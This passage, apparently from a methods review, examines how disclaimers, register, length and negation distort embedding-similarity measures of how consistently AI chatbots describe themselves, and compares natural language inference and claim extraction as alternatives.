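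The score falls when a disclaimer that was in every answer starts to appear in only some of them. Suppose five of ten answers carry a disclaimer with a share of 0.5, the other five carry none, and r is 0.2 throughout. Pairs with two disclaimers score 0.60, pairs with none score 0.20, and mixed pairs score 0.14, so the mean is 0.26. If all ten answers had the disclaimer, the mean would be 0.60. If a new version of a chatbot dropped its disclaimer half the time, its self-description would therefore seem much less stable, even if its claims were exactly as consistent as before.

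Real embedders depart from this model in several ways. They compute one vector from the whole text, so p isn't simply the disclaimer's share of the words. Disclaimers also vary in wording from answer to answer, which lowers their contribution. And a sentence such as "I do not have feelings" isn't perpendicular to claims about feelings. The similarity it adds is real agreement when the question was "Do you have feelings?", because the sentence is the answer, but it is a confound when the language model attaches the sentence to answers about something else.

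No published experiment seems to have added disclaimers to AI self-descriptions and measured how the similarity score changed. The nearest evidence comes from legal and administrative documents, which also repeat set phrases. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021), a study of legislation, found that template text creates "an arbitrary similarity between bills that are otherwise unrelated in policy". Annotators would probably have labelled two passages of template text as identical or almost identical, so the researchers had them mark it for removal.

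In *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), researchers grouped government decisions by the similarity of their embeddings and looked at the text at the centre of each group. In the vast majority of groups, this text contained boilerplate, and the share grew as they divided the documents into more groups. This suggests that boilerplate affects which documents an embedder places close together. It doesn't show how much, because officials use the same template for the same kind of decision, so those documents would also be similar in content.

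A researcher could easily test the effect of disclaimers directly on self-descriptions by adding one fixed disclaimer to every answer in a set, embedding the answers again and comparing the new score with the original. The claims would be the same both times, so any increase would be due to the disclaimer.

### Register and source

Answers in the assistant register share a style even when they have no sentence in common. To test whether this style affects the score, a researcher has to change how a text is written while keeping what it says the same.

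In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) paired summaries of the same US Supreme Court case from Wikipedia, LexisNexis and Oyez, and summaries of the same Swiss court decision in German, French and Italian. For each document, they checked whether its counterpart was the nearest one in the embedding space. In one multilingual search test, this was true for only 18 percent of the documents. After they removed the information about language from the vectors, the figure rose to 83 percent. The documents were the same in both cases, so language must have caused most of the failures.

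German and French differ far more than two registers of English do. Fan and colleagues made a closer comparison, using English texts from two sources, summaries of congressional bills and newspaper articles. They grouped the texts by their all-mpnet vectors and measured how far each group kept to a single policy topic. The score was 0.37, where 1 means that every group has one topic, and it rose to 0.50 after they removed the information about the source. The original groups therefore partly reflected where the texts came from.

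Fan and colleagues explain this with a model in which each vector is the sum of content, known confounders such as source or language, unknown confounders, and noise. Multiplying two such sums produces many terms, and only the product of the two content parts measures what the researcher wants to measure. Developers often draw each training batch from one source, so the embedder is rarely trained to match content across sources and can place texts from different sources in different regions of the space.

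In their experiments, texts that belonged together scored as less similar when they came from different sources. The answers in a set of self-descriptions all come from one source, which raises the similarity of every pair.

Some evidence suggests that embedders respond to the way language models write. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites research in which neural search systems ranked text by language models above comparable text by people, and later work that found directions in the embedding space associated with this difference. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, the study mentioned earlier, four chatbots and a human reviewer answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper. The chatbots' answers had an average similarity of 0.586 to each other and 0.497 to the reviewer's. The study suggests that similar training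 and response formats contributed to the higher similarity among the chatbots, but they may also have agreed more about the content.

*We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) tried to separate the two explanations. It compared people and language models on a creativity test that involves finding unusual uses for everyday objects. The models' answers tended to share a structure, which could have made them look more alike than their ideas were. The researchers therefore changed the prompts, filtered the answers by hand, and in one analysis kept only one-word answers. The models' answers still varied less than people's did. Although register can raise the score, a high score for model-written text may also reflect real similarity in content.

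The best evidence against a large effect of register comes from *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a set of tests for how well vectors capture style. General-purpose embedders did badly on it. One group of tests used the cosine between two texts to judge whether they shared an author or another stylistic label, usually with the topic controlled. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53 and all-mpnet 64, where guessing would score 50 and the best style embedder scored 73. When content and style compete, similarity scores from general-purpose embedders mostly reflect content.

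Style may still affect the vectors despite poor results on such tests. Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic features from the vectors, leaving out features likely to depend on meaning. With Qwen3's vectors, the classifiers were right about 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five equal groups. Ten answers to one question also differ from the tests because they are all on the same topic, which leaves less variation in content to outweigh any effect of style.

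### Layout

Chatbots also have layout habits, such as using headings, bullet points and bold type. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, counted these elements in two models' answers to 80 prompts from a general chat benchmark. Qwen 2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and Llama 3.3 70B 406 times, although their answers were about equally long. They then trained two copies of a smaller model, one on each large model's answers. The copy trained on Qwen's answers used bold type 808 times and the other 331 times. On average, the copies used layout elements about as often as the models they were trained on (ratios of 0.91 and 1.05), while the ratio between the two copies was 2.61.

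A model therefore keeps a similar layout across subjects and can pass it on through training. Ten self-descriptions from one model will probably share that layout. Feuer and Hegde didn't measure how layout affects cosine similarity, and the effect may well be small for embedders that give little weight to asterisks and hash signs. A researcher can rule it out by stripping the formatting before embedding the answers.

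### The question's words and topic

When asked "How would you describe yourself?", many chatbots begin with "I would describe myself as". The phrase adds the same words to every answer and gives no information about the model.

Liu and Shu's Reddit data offer some evidence on how much repeated words matter. Liu and Shu measured how similar a reply was to the comment it answered, compared with another comment from the same thread. Conservatives' replies to liberals scored 0.017 higher than liberals' replies to each other. Replies between the two camps also quoted the comment they answered more often. When Liu and Shu left out replies with quotations, the difference fell to 0.009, so about half of what looked like closer engagement came from copied text.

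A shared topic raises the score even when the texts don't repeat words. Liu and Shu found that two comments from the same thread were about twice as similar as unrelated ones. They also found, across 30 political events, that comments from different threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. Nearly all of the increase lay along one direction in the embedding space, which represented the week's main topic, and comments within a single thread became no more alike. People were discussing the same news without necessarily making the same points about it. Answers to one question about the self always share a topic, so some of their similarity will come from that shared topic.

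### Longer answers look more alike

A second idealised model deals with length. Suppose an answer's vector is the average of the vectors of its k sentences, and that any two sentences have a cosine of r, whether they come from the same answer or from different ones. The dot product of two averages is then r. Each average has a squared length of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, because sentences that point in different directions partly cancel out. Dividing gives

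cosine of two answers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When r is 0.3, the similarity is 0.30 for answers of one sentence, 0.56 for three and 0.81 for ten. The sentences are no more alike in the long answers than in the short ones. The similarity rises because averaging over more sentences removes more of what is particular to each and leaves what they all share. This formula, like the disclaimer formula, is an illustration.

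Liu and Shu measured the effect by taking 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cutting each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the comments and their authors were the same at every length. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the ten-word figures, with ten words counted as one sentence and 150 words as eight.

| Embedder | First 10 words | First 150 words | Formula |
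|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, token average | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| BGE base | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.87 |
| all-mpnet | between 0.125 and 0.151 | between 0.125 and 0.151 | at least 0.53 |

Similarity rose with length for two of the embedders, but by much less than the formula gives, and all-mpnet showed no steady trend. One reason is that sentences from the same comment are usually more alike than sentences from different comments. If w is the average cosine between sentences in the same comment and r is the average between sentences in different comments, the formula for k sentences becomes kr / (1 + (k − 1)w). With r at 0.3 and w at 0.6, ten sentences give 0.47 instead of 0.81. A w of about 0.70 would reproduce the BGE figure. Fitting all-mpnet would unrealistically require all the sentences in a comment to have the same vector, so simple averaging describes that embedder poorly.

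The corrected formula also fits an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They lengthened sentences in three ways: repeating each one up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed, and joining it to random sentences from the same corpus. Repetition makes w equal to 1, so the formula gives no increase. With BGE large, repetition had only a small effect on scientific abstracts. Joining random sentences, which lowers w to about r, reduced the average distance roughly three times as much. Gao and colleagues conclude that the variety of content within a text matters more than its length.

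This could make similarity scores for self-descriptions quite sensitive to length. A long answer to "What are you?" often covers training, purpose, memory, feelings and limitations, which are different enough to average out. Ten answers that cover the same topics could have similar embeddings even if they say different things about each one.

### How length can produce a false finding

Liu and Shu looked into length because of an earlier study by Liu. Using averaged DeBERTa embeddings, that study had found that conservative users' comments on Reddit became unexpectedly similar after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed much less. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stayed at about that length. Similarity fell as the comments got shorter and stopped falling when their length leveled off, which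 appeared in the statistical model as a break in the trend.

To check this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any user, camp or month. The random comments still reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two camps. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, the same embedder showed a jump in similarity after ChatGPT's release. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and random answers of the same lengths produced a jump at least as large.

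It is hard to predict whether similarity will rise or fall with length. On Stack Exchange, it rose with length under DeBERTa, fell with length up to about 40 words under all-mpnet, and hardly changed under BGE. On Reddit, it rose clearly with length under BGE.

Length doesn't explain every difference in similarity between two sets of texts. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which short stories by people who had received an idea from an AI were more alike than stories by people who hadn't. The AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, but the difference in similarity appeared with all three embedders, and with DeBERTa it remained, though smaller and less certain, after a correction for length. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that used embedding similarity in this way. Of these, 14 used a similarity-trained or commercial embedder and didn't compare time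 periods, and Liu and Shu rated none of the 14 as at risk. That is somewhat reassuring for studies of self-descriptions, though length would again be a problem if a prompt made a model write twice as much.

### Answers of unequal length

Answers in a set may differ greatly in length. In the simple averaging model, the cosine of a short answer and a long one is the geometric mean of the score for two short answers and the score for two long ones. With r at 0.3, a one-sentence answer and a ten-sentence answer have a cosine of √(0.30 × 0.81), or 0.49. A set with mixed lengths would therefore score lower than a set of long answers, again with no difference in the claims.

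*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes that length alone is unlikely to change the cosine much. It compared paragraphs with paraphrases of various lengths and correlated each component of the vectors with the relative length of the text. The correlations centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. However, the test looked at one component at a time, and many weak correlations can add up. Liu and Shu instead measured how close each comment lay to the average direction of all comments. This closeness correlated with the logarithm of the comment's length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

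Length also reduces the effect of any single difference. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) points out that changing one word can matter more in a sentence of five words than in one of twenty. The averaging model gives the same result for sentences in an answer. When r is 0.3, two answers of two sentences each have a cosine of 0.73 if they share one sentence, and two answers of ten sentences each have a cosine of 0.98 if they share nine. The sentence that differs might be the only one about whether the model has experiences, and it could even contradict its counterpart with little effect on the score. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, nearly identical sentences have a cosine of 0.98 after one of them is negated.

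### Two answers with the same style and different claims

The two invented answers below respond to "How would you describe yourself?" Each column, read from top to bottom, is one complete answer.

| Answer A | Answer B | What the phrases have in common |
|---|---|---|
| That's a great question! How would I describe myself? | That's a thoughtful question! How would I describe myself? | A compliment and an echo of the question, with no information about the model |
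| As an AI language model, I don't experience the world the way humans do. | As an AI language model, I don't experience the world the way people do. | A stock disclaimer; both answers do make this claim, but a chatbot could add it to almost any answer about itself |
| I am software that predicts the next word from patterns in text. | I am a curious companion who enjoys a good argument with anyone. | Only "I am"; A describes a mechanism and B a personality |
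| That said, it's worth noting that researchers still debate these questions. | That said, it's important to note that these questions remain open. | A hedge typical of the assistant register, with nearly the same meaning in both |
| Engineers set my behaviour during training, and it stays fixed afterwards. | My mood follows the conversation, and some subjects really delight me. | Sentence structure and length; A is about the origin of its behaviour and B about moods and tastes |
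| I hope that helps! Would you like to explore any part further? | I hope this helps! Would you like to discuss any part further? | A closing offer that would fit any subject |

Each answer has 69 words, 23 of which belong to the two claims in the third and fifth rows. If the other 46 words made up two thirds of each vector, the disclaimer formula with r at 0.2 would give the pair a cosine of 0.84. Under the same model, a third answer containing only A's two claims would have a cosine of only 0.45 with A, even if those claims had exactly the same vector as they do in A.

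## Can opposite self-descriptions receive a high score?

Yes, opposite self-descriptions can receive a high score. "I have experiences of some kind" and "I do not have experiences of any kind" can't both be true, but five of the six words in the first sentence also occur in the second, and both are about whether the speaker has experiences. Neither contains a greeting, a closing offer or formatting, so removing those features from the answers wouldn't solve the problem.

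The human ratings that developers use to test embedders give a lot of credit for a shared topic, even when two texts say different things about it. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) explains that the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, gives 0 to sentences on different topics, 0.4 to sentences that share some details, and 0.6 to roughly equivalent sentences with an important difference. The scale has no value for contradiction. A rater could reasonably give "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" a 0.6, so an embedder can do well on such a test and still score opposites as similar.

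### Why opposites end up close together

Embedders learn what words mean largely from the words around them, and opposites often appear with the same surrounding words. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead standard models to place "hot" and "cold" close together.

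Contrastive training adds to this because most of its matching pairs share a topic, such as a title and its article. Moghadasi (2026) points out in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" are a nearly ideal match by that standard. Some training sets, such as Sentence-BERT's, include contradictions, but these are a small part of a modern general-purpose embedder's training data.

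Moghadasi tested eleven embedders from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors told praise from criticism with up to 91.3 percent accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for pairs of sentences with the same opinion than for pairs with opposite opinions. Opinion accounts for only 2.4 to 6.7 percent of the vectors' variance in the four embedders for which Moghadasi gives a figure. Newer and larger embedders had no clear advantage.

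As a rough example, suppose the part of a vector that encodes whether a claim is affirmed or denied makes up 4 percent of the vector's squared length. Reversing that part and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.96 − 0.04, or 0.92. The negation in the pair of long sentences from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* even raised their cosine from 0.96 to 0.98.

Averaging token vectors probably contributes to the high score too, since "not" is only one of the eight words in the denial above. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) chose an embedder that uses only the last token's vector, because averaging may dilute a small change of fact. That embedder still missed almost every changed fact, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

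### Tests on recent embedders

Cao used an automatic tool to negate sentences from a standard test set, then checked whether embedders placed each sentence closer to a good paraphrase or to its own negation. Eight recent embedders placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase 77 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. A harder test combined negation with antonyms, as in "not awake" for "asleep", and offered three options. Two older embedders got 33 percent right, which is no better than guessing. The eight newer ones averaged 59 percent, and the best embedder built on a large language model reached 82 percent. Newer embedders therefore fail less often, but the improvement is uneven, as two other embedders built on large language models scored only 55 and 59 percent.

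Adeola tested how changing a fact affects similarity scores for texts of about 116 words. For each text, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact altered and a faithful rewrite in another style. Over 8,327 texts, the original had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the altered copy and 0.827 with the faithful rewrite, and the altered copy scored higher in 99.6 percent of cases. The embedder was small, with 80 million parameters, and the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their scores. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrite expanded the text least, the altered copy scored 0.12 higher on average.

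Larger embedders have the same weakness. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to search for arguments that supported or attacked a claim. In one test, 39.7 percent of the arguments it returned were on the right topic but took the wrong side. That figure fell to 2 percent after the model was trained on examples with opposite stances, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from what embedders learn, not from representing each text as a single vector.

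*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang et al., 2026) edited about 63,000 passages to support the opposite of their original claims. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the edit changed a passage's similarity to the search query by a median of only 0.01, so reversing the claim had little effect on how well the passage matched its topic. This doesn't directly measure how similar the two versions are to each other, because the queries were about the topic and didn't favour either claim.

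Many tests of negation are flawed because they measure wording as well as meaning, according to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026). People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, whereas a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. Frias built 80 pairs from 20 short texts so that agreeing and opposing pairs had similar word overlap. When Frias compared closely worded opposites with distantly worded agreements, every opposing pair had a higher cosine similarity than every agreeing pair in 13 of 18 comparisons. With overlap matched, the two best embedders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal between 79 and 90 percent of the time, while the embedder used in a deployed product performed at about chance.

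The corpus is small and had one annotator, but the result is plausible because negation affects the output of good embedders, and differences in wording can have a larger effect. In ordinary data, cosine similarity also partly reflects what sentences claim. On 9,824 pairs of short sentences, Adeola's base embedder averaged 0.52 when the first sentence entailed the second and 0.30 when it contradicted it. Contradictions in that collection often describe a different scene, which makes them easier to detect than a reversed self-description.

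### Hedges, degrees and answers that contradict themselves

A chatbot's answer about itself is often neither a plain yes nor a plain no. "I am uncertain whether I feel" and "I do not feel" are different claims, and a set of answers that moves between them is less stable than one that always denies. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give the cosines of three sentences with "Global warming is real" under all-mpnet:

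| Sentence | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax. | 0.81 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 0.78 |
| There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real. | 0.72 |

The flat denial scored higher than the emphatic agreement, and the hedge scored lowest. Truong and colleagues then retrained the embedder to place a sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones, which lowered the denial's score to 0.39. That ordering is debatable for self-descriptions, because "It is unclear whether I feel" is not obviously closer to "I feel" than to "I do not feel".

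Changes of degree are also hard to detect. In one of Frias's collections, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. A change from "I always value honesty" to "I usually value honesty" could similarly go unnoticed.

*Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025) tested 672 contrasts in short synthetic reports of visual experience, such as "I saw a pattern" against "I imagined a pattern". When the altered report differed from the original by very few words, the embedder MiniLM always gave a faithful paraphrase a higher similarity score than a negated report, but never a higher score than a report with a different duration. An embedder that passes a negation test may therefore still fail to distinguish a passing interest from a lasting one.

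Some answers contradict themselves, such as "I have no feelings, but I love this question". Suppose the vector of such an answer lies midway between the vectors of an assertion and a denial, which have a cosine of c. Its cosine with each of them is then √((1 + c)/2). If c is 0.4, this is 0.84, so the answer is much more similar to the assertion and the denial than they are to each other. Ten copies of the answer would score 1, and the score would not reveal the contradiction.

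### The same claim in different words

The reverse error occurs when answers agree but are worded differently. A model might output "My parameters stay fixed between sessions, so I retain nothing from earlier conversations" in one run and "Every hello finds me newborn, with no yesterday behind me" in another. Both answers mean that the model doesn't remember earlier conversations, but they share no words.

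Lin gives a geometric example of how a paraphrase can score lower than a contradiction. In slightly different notation, let v be the share of a vector's squared length that encodes yes or no, and let ρ be the cosine between the remaining parts of an answer and its paraphrase. Then

cosine with the paraphrase = (1 − v)ρ + v

cosine with a word-for-word reversal = 1 − 2v.

With v at 0.04 and ρ at 0.8, the paraphrase scores 0.81 and the reversal scores 0.92. If every pair had these values, ten answers that made the same claim in different words would have a mean of 0.81. Five identical assertions and five identical denials would have a mean of (20 × 1 + 25 × 0.92)/45, or 0.96, so a model that contradicts itself from one run to the next would seem more stable than one that always makes the same claim.

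The measured effect of restyling varies. Adeola found an average cosine of 0.79 between versions with the same content in a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used language models to change the style of texts from 19 English test sets. The average score of three embedders fell from 70.5 to 64.6 or 67.3, depending on the rewriting model, though some of the drop may come from rewrites that changed the meaning. None of these tests used poetic self-descriptions, which could differ more from technical ones than two styles of prose do.

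A similarity score, whether high or low, therefore cannot show by itself whether answers agree. Determining that also requires checking their claims.

### What natural language inference adds

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of automatically classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The first text entails the second if the second must be true whenever the first is. A good NLI model would label the two sentences about experiences a contradiction, however many words they share. NLI models usually process both texts together, as the original BERT did.

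van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, compared search models on two negation tests and found that only those that read texts together did reasonably well on both. Joint reading isn't sufficient, though. When Sparacino and colleagues added a model that reads the query and the argument together, the share of wrong-side arguments fell only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent.

NLI can work well on single sentences. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) altered sentences by rule, for example by negating a verb or swapping who did what to whom. They kept only the pairs of original and altered sentences that an NLI model labelled contradictory with more than 90 percent confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of them. The check doesn't show how many contradictions the model missed.

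One answer can entail another without the reverse being true, so a single entailment label can't establish that two answers mean the same thing. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. It also includes the question in the judging model's prompt, because an answer such as "None at all" makes no clear claim without it. The labels below follow from the definitions, not from a model's output.

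| Answer A | Answer B | A to B | B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have experiences of some kind. | I do not have experiences of any kind. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| I learned from text and have no feelings. | I have no feelings. | Entailment | Neutral |
| I learned from text and have no feelings. | I have no feelings and forget each conversation. | Neutral | Neutral |
| I am uncertain whether I feel. | I do not feel. | Neutral | Neutral |
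| I am uncertain whether I feel. | I feel. | Neutral | Neutral |
| I have no feelings, but I love this question. | I have no feelings. | Entailment or contradiction | Contradiction |

The third pair shows that a single label can hide how much two long answers agree. Two self-descriptions could share nine claims and still be neutral in both directions because each adds a different tenth claim. If their tenth claims conflicted, the label "contradiction" would be correct but would not reflect the nine claims they share.

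A hedge paired with a denial gets the same label as a hedge paired with an assertion, but people read hedges as a matter of degree. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated the confidence of sentences from 0 to 100. Their ratings ranged from 25 to 45 for a sentence that began "I cannot confirm" and from 45 to 65 for one that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been". Three labels can't express such differences, and the annotators also disagreed with each other by up to 20 points on each sentence.

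Classifying each answer separately can also treat different self-descriptions as the same. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, the classifier gave a 1 to answers that reported an experience and a 0 to those that denied or failed to report one, so a hedge could receive the same label as a denial. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) has a separate class for hedges but assigns answers by matching phrases in a fixed order. "I'm not sure, but I do not think I feel anything" matches the patterns for both hedging and denial, so it goes into whichever class is checked first.

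NLI models can also fail on unfamiliar text. Frias tested how well one model could tell faithful rewrites from unfaithful ones, using a score where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.831 on one collection but 0.533 on another from a separate writing session.

Using a large language model as the judge doesn't guarantee better results. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48 percent of the time on average when the question was negated. Abrishamchian and colleagues had two language models judge whether a claim and its negated version could both be true, and the models agreed on about 53 percent of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Two human annotators also differed on a sample of 120 pairs, with one confirming a genuine contradiction in 90 percent and the other in 78 percent.

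## Does it help to compare only the words that make a claim?

Comparing only the words that make a claim should remove much of the similarity that comes from greetings, stock disclaimers and closing offers. In the invented pair of 69-word answers, it would leave 23 words in each, and the cosine would fall from 0.84 to the 0.2 assumed for the claims. It wouldn't help with opposite claims, because both would remain. The size of the benefit is unknown, since nobody seems to have published scores for the same set of AI self-descriptions before and after removing the filler.

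### How the procedure works

The researcher first splits each answer into clauses, because one sentence can combine a disclaimer with a claim, as in "I have no feelings, but I put honesty first". The researcher then labels each clause as a claim, a disclaimer, politeness, a restatement of the question, or general background such as "Philosophers have debated this for centuries". The claims, in their original words and order, form the answer's content-only span. Finally, the researcher embeds these spans and calculates their mean pairwise similarity.

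Some answers will have no claims left to compare. Dropping them from the set would be a mistake, because a model that declines to describe itself in three runs out of ten is less stable than one that always gives the same description. The number of answers without claims should appear beside the score.

Fact-checkers have built tools for a similar job. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes one called Claimify, which takes a question and a chatbot's answer and works through the answer sentence by sentence. A language model first removes anything unverifiable, then discards sentences whose meaning remains ambiguous in context, and finally breaks the rest into claims that make sense alone. If a claim depends on the question, Claimify can add the missing words in brackets.

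Without changes, such a tool could delete much of what a study of self-descriptions examines. "I enjoy conversations like this one" isn't verifiable in the ordinary sense, and "I have something like preferences" is ambiguous, so both might be removed. The remaining sentences would be the plainer ones about training and software, on which a model's answers probably vary least. The tool's bracketed additions cause a smaller problem. If the tool expanded "None at all" to "[I have] none at all [of the feelings you mention]", similar additions in every answer would restore the restatement that the researcher wanted to remove.

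### Four ways to find the claims

| Method | Keeps the original wording | Takes account of the question | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase list | Yes | Only with a separate list for each question | Misses disclaimers in new wording |
| Trained boilerplate detector | Yes | Depends on its training | Treats a claim as filler because the model often repeats it |
| Language model with a fixed template | Only if it copies spans | If the prompt includes the question | Changes or drops claims |
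| Restricted answer format | No extraction needed | Yes | Changes the answer itself |

A phrase list is the easiest method to inspect and gives the same result every time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to count hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and any word beginning with "seem". The list matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may", and a match is ignored if "not" or another negation is among the three tokens before it. A list of disclaimers could work the same way, but it would catch "As an AI language model" and miss "Being software, I have no inner life".

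Trained detectors can recognise wording that isn't on any list. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used about 3,000 chats to build classifiers that predict whether a reply will be a refusal, a response to thanks, a greeting or ordinary conversation. The classifiers use only the probabilities that the language model assigns to the first token of the reply, and they were right 97.4 to 99.8 percent of the time across seven models. However, they classify whole replies, so a self-description that opens with a disclaimer and then makes five claims would get a single label.

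Kainan and Zychlinski define boilerplate as responses that are interchangeable within their class. This works for "You're welcome!" but not for self-descriptions, because a stable claim also produces interchangeable answers, such as "No, I have no feelings" ten times. A method by Ye and colleagues (2025), which Kainan and Zychlinski describe, would have the same problem. It shuffles inputs and outputs and treats the tokens that remain predictable as boilerplate. A sincere claim that the model made in every answer would remain predictable after almost any question, just as "As an AI language model" would.

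A language model can instead label each span of the text. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* tests this approach. Annotators grouped documents that shared a template, which gave 100 pairs. A model divided each document into template and content, and the researchers swapped the contents within each pair. If the division is right, the first document's template combined with the second's content should reproduce the second document. The recombined text differed from the real document by about 1 percent of the words when GPT-5 made the division and about 2 percent when GPT-5-mini did.

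The swap test doesn't catch a model that labels every word as content, because such a model would swap the entire documents and get a perfect result. The researchers therefore also measured how much boilerplate each model found, and report 75.6 percent for GPT-5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-5-mini. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as shares of all the words in a document but then describes them as shares of the boilerplate.

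An extractor that misses some boilerplate could still be useful. In the idealised disclaimer formula, if the disclaimer has a share of 0.5, removing three quarters of its weight lowers the cosine of two mostly different answers from 0.60 to 0.25.

Other extractors rewrite the answer as a list of claims or fill in a template, and their output depends on the instructions. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system that splits sentences into single claims, gives all its models the same prompt because separate prompts had produced an unfair gap of up to 0.14 in Semantic-F1, one of its performance measures. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the factual-precision scores of biographies changed with the extraction method, and that every method missed some claims.

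A researcher can avoid having to extract claims by asking for answers too short to contain filler, such as the five-adjective lists or one sentence of at most fifteen words. But a model that hedges at length in free text may give a flat yes or no when limited to fifteen words, so the short answers could be stable while the long ones are not. Asking the same question in both formats would show whether the claims match.

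### The core-claim experiment

Balani and Panda used a template in their study of a Gemini model. They asked twelve questions 30 times each at a temperature of 0.7 and had a language model reduce each of the 360 answers to a short core claim. They then calculated each question's instability from its 435 pairs of claims instead of the full answers.

| Four questions about | Induction prompt first | What the template extracted | Mean instability | Range |
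|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own experience | Yes | Stance and brief reason | 0.343 | 0.295 to 0.384 |
| Philosophy, such as free will | No | Stance and brief reason | 0.192 | 0.181 to 0.197 |
| Verifiable matters, such as a derivative | No | Conclusion and method | 0.105 | 0.063 to 0.187 |

Each of the four questions about experience was less stable than every other question. Balani and Panda consider the philosophy questions the more informative comparison, because those also lack an answer that anyone can check. Both groups used the same template, so the template can't explain the gap between them.

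However, the induction prompt alone could make the answers about experience more varied. Only the questions about experience followed this prompt, which comes from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. In each of these trials, the model first replied to the prompt and then answered the question with that reply still in the conversation. The 30 answers to a question about experience therefore followed 30 different texts, while the 30 answers to a philosophical question all followed the same text.

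The induction may even have reversed the ranking. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* points out that the control conditions in the original experiments nearly always produced denials. Without the induction, the Gemini model might have denied having experiences almost every time, and the experience questions could have been among the most stable. A fair test would ask both the experience and the philosophy questions with and without the induction. Using the same reply to the induction in every trial would also show how much of the variation comes from the changing replies.

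Another problem with comparisons to the verifiable questions is that their answers are extracted with a different template. A proof that the square root of two is irrational has one possible conclusion and a standard method, so the extracts will be nearly identical, whereas a stance and a reason can vary more. Balani and Panda acknowledge that the extractor may compress different kinds of answers differently and so affect the scores.

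The experiment also has no baseline from unrelated answers. An instability of 0.343 means a similarity of 0.657, but two unrelated extracts could score well above 0 because each consists of a stance and a reason. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much more similar the answers about experience were than unrelated answers would be.

Counting the stances would answer part of the question without embeddings. The template allows four: affirms, denies, uncertain and depends. If 29 of the 30 extracts affirmed an experience, the model's position was stable and the variation came from its reasons. A split between affirming and denying would mean the self-description itself was unstable.

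### When the disclaimer is the answer

The same sentence can be filler after one question and the answer to another, so the labels have to depend on the question rather than on a single list of disclaimers. The table shows two invented answers and the label each clause would get after each question.

| Clause | After "What do you value?" | After "Do you have feelings?" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: Great question! | Politeness | Politeness |
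| Answer 1: I am an AI and have no feelings, | Disclaimer | Claim |
| Answer 1: but I put honesty first. | Claim | Background |
| Answer 2: Thanks for asking! | Politeness | Politeness |
| Answer 2: I am an AI and have no feelings, | Disclaimer | Claim |
| Answer 2: but my priority is making people laugh. | Claim | Background |

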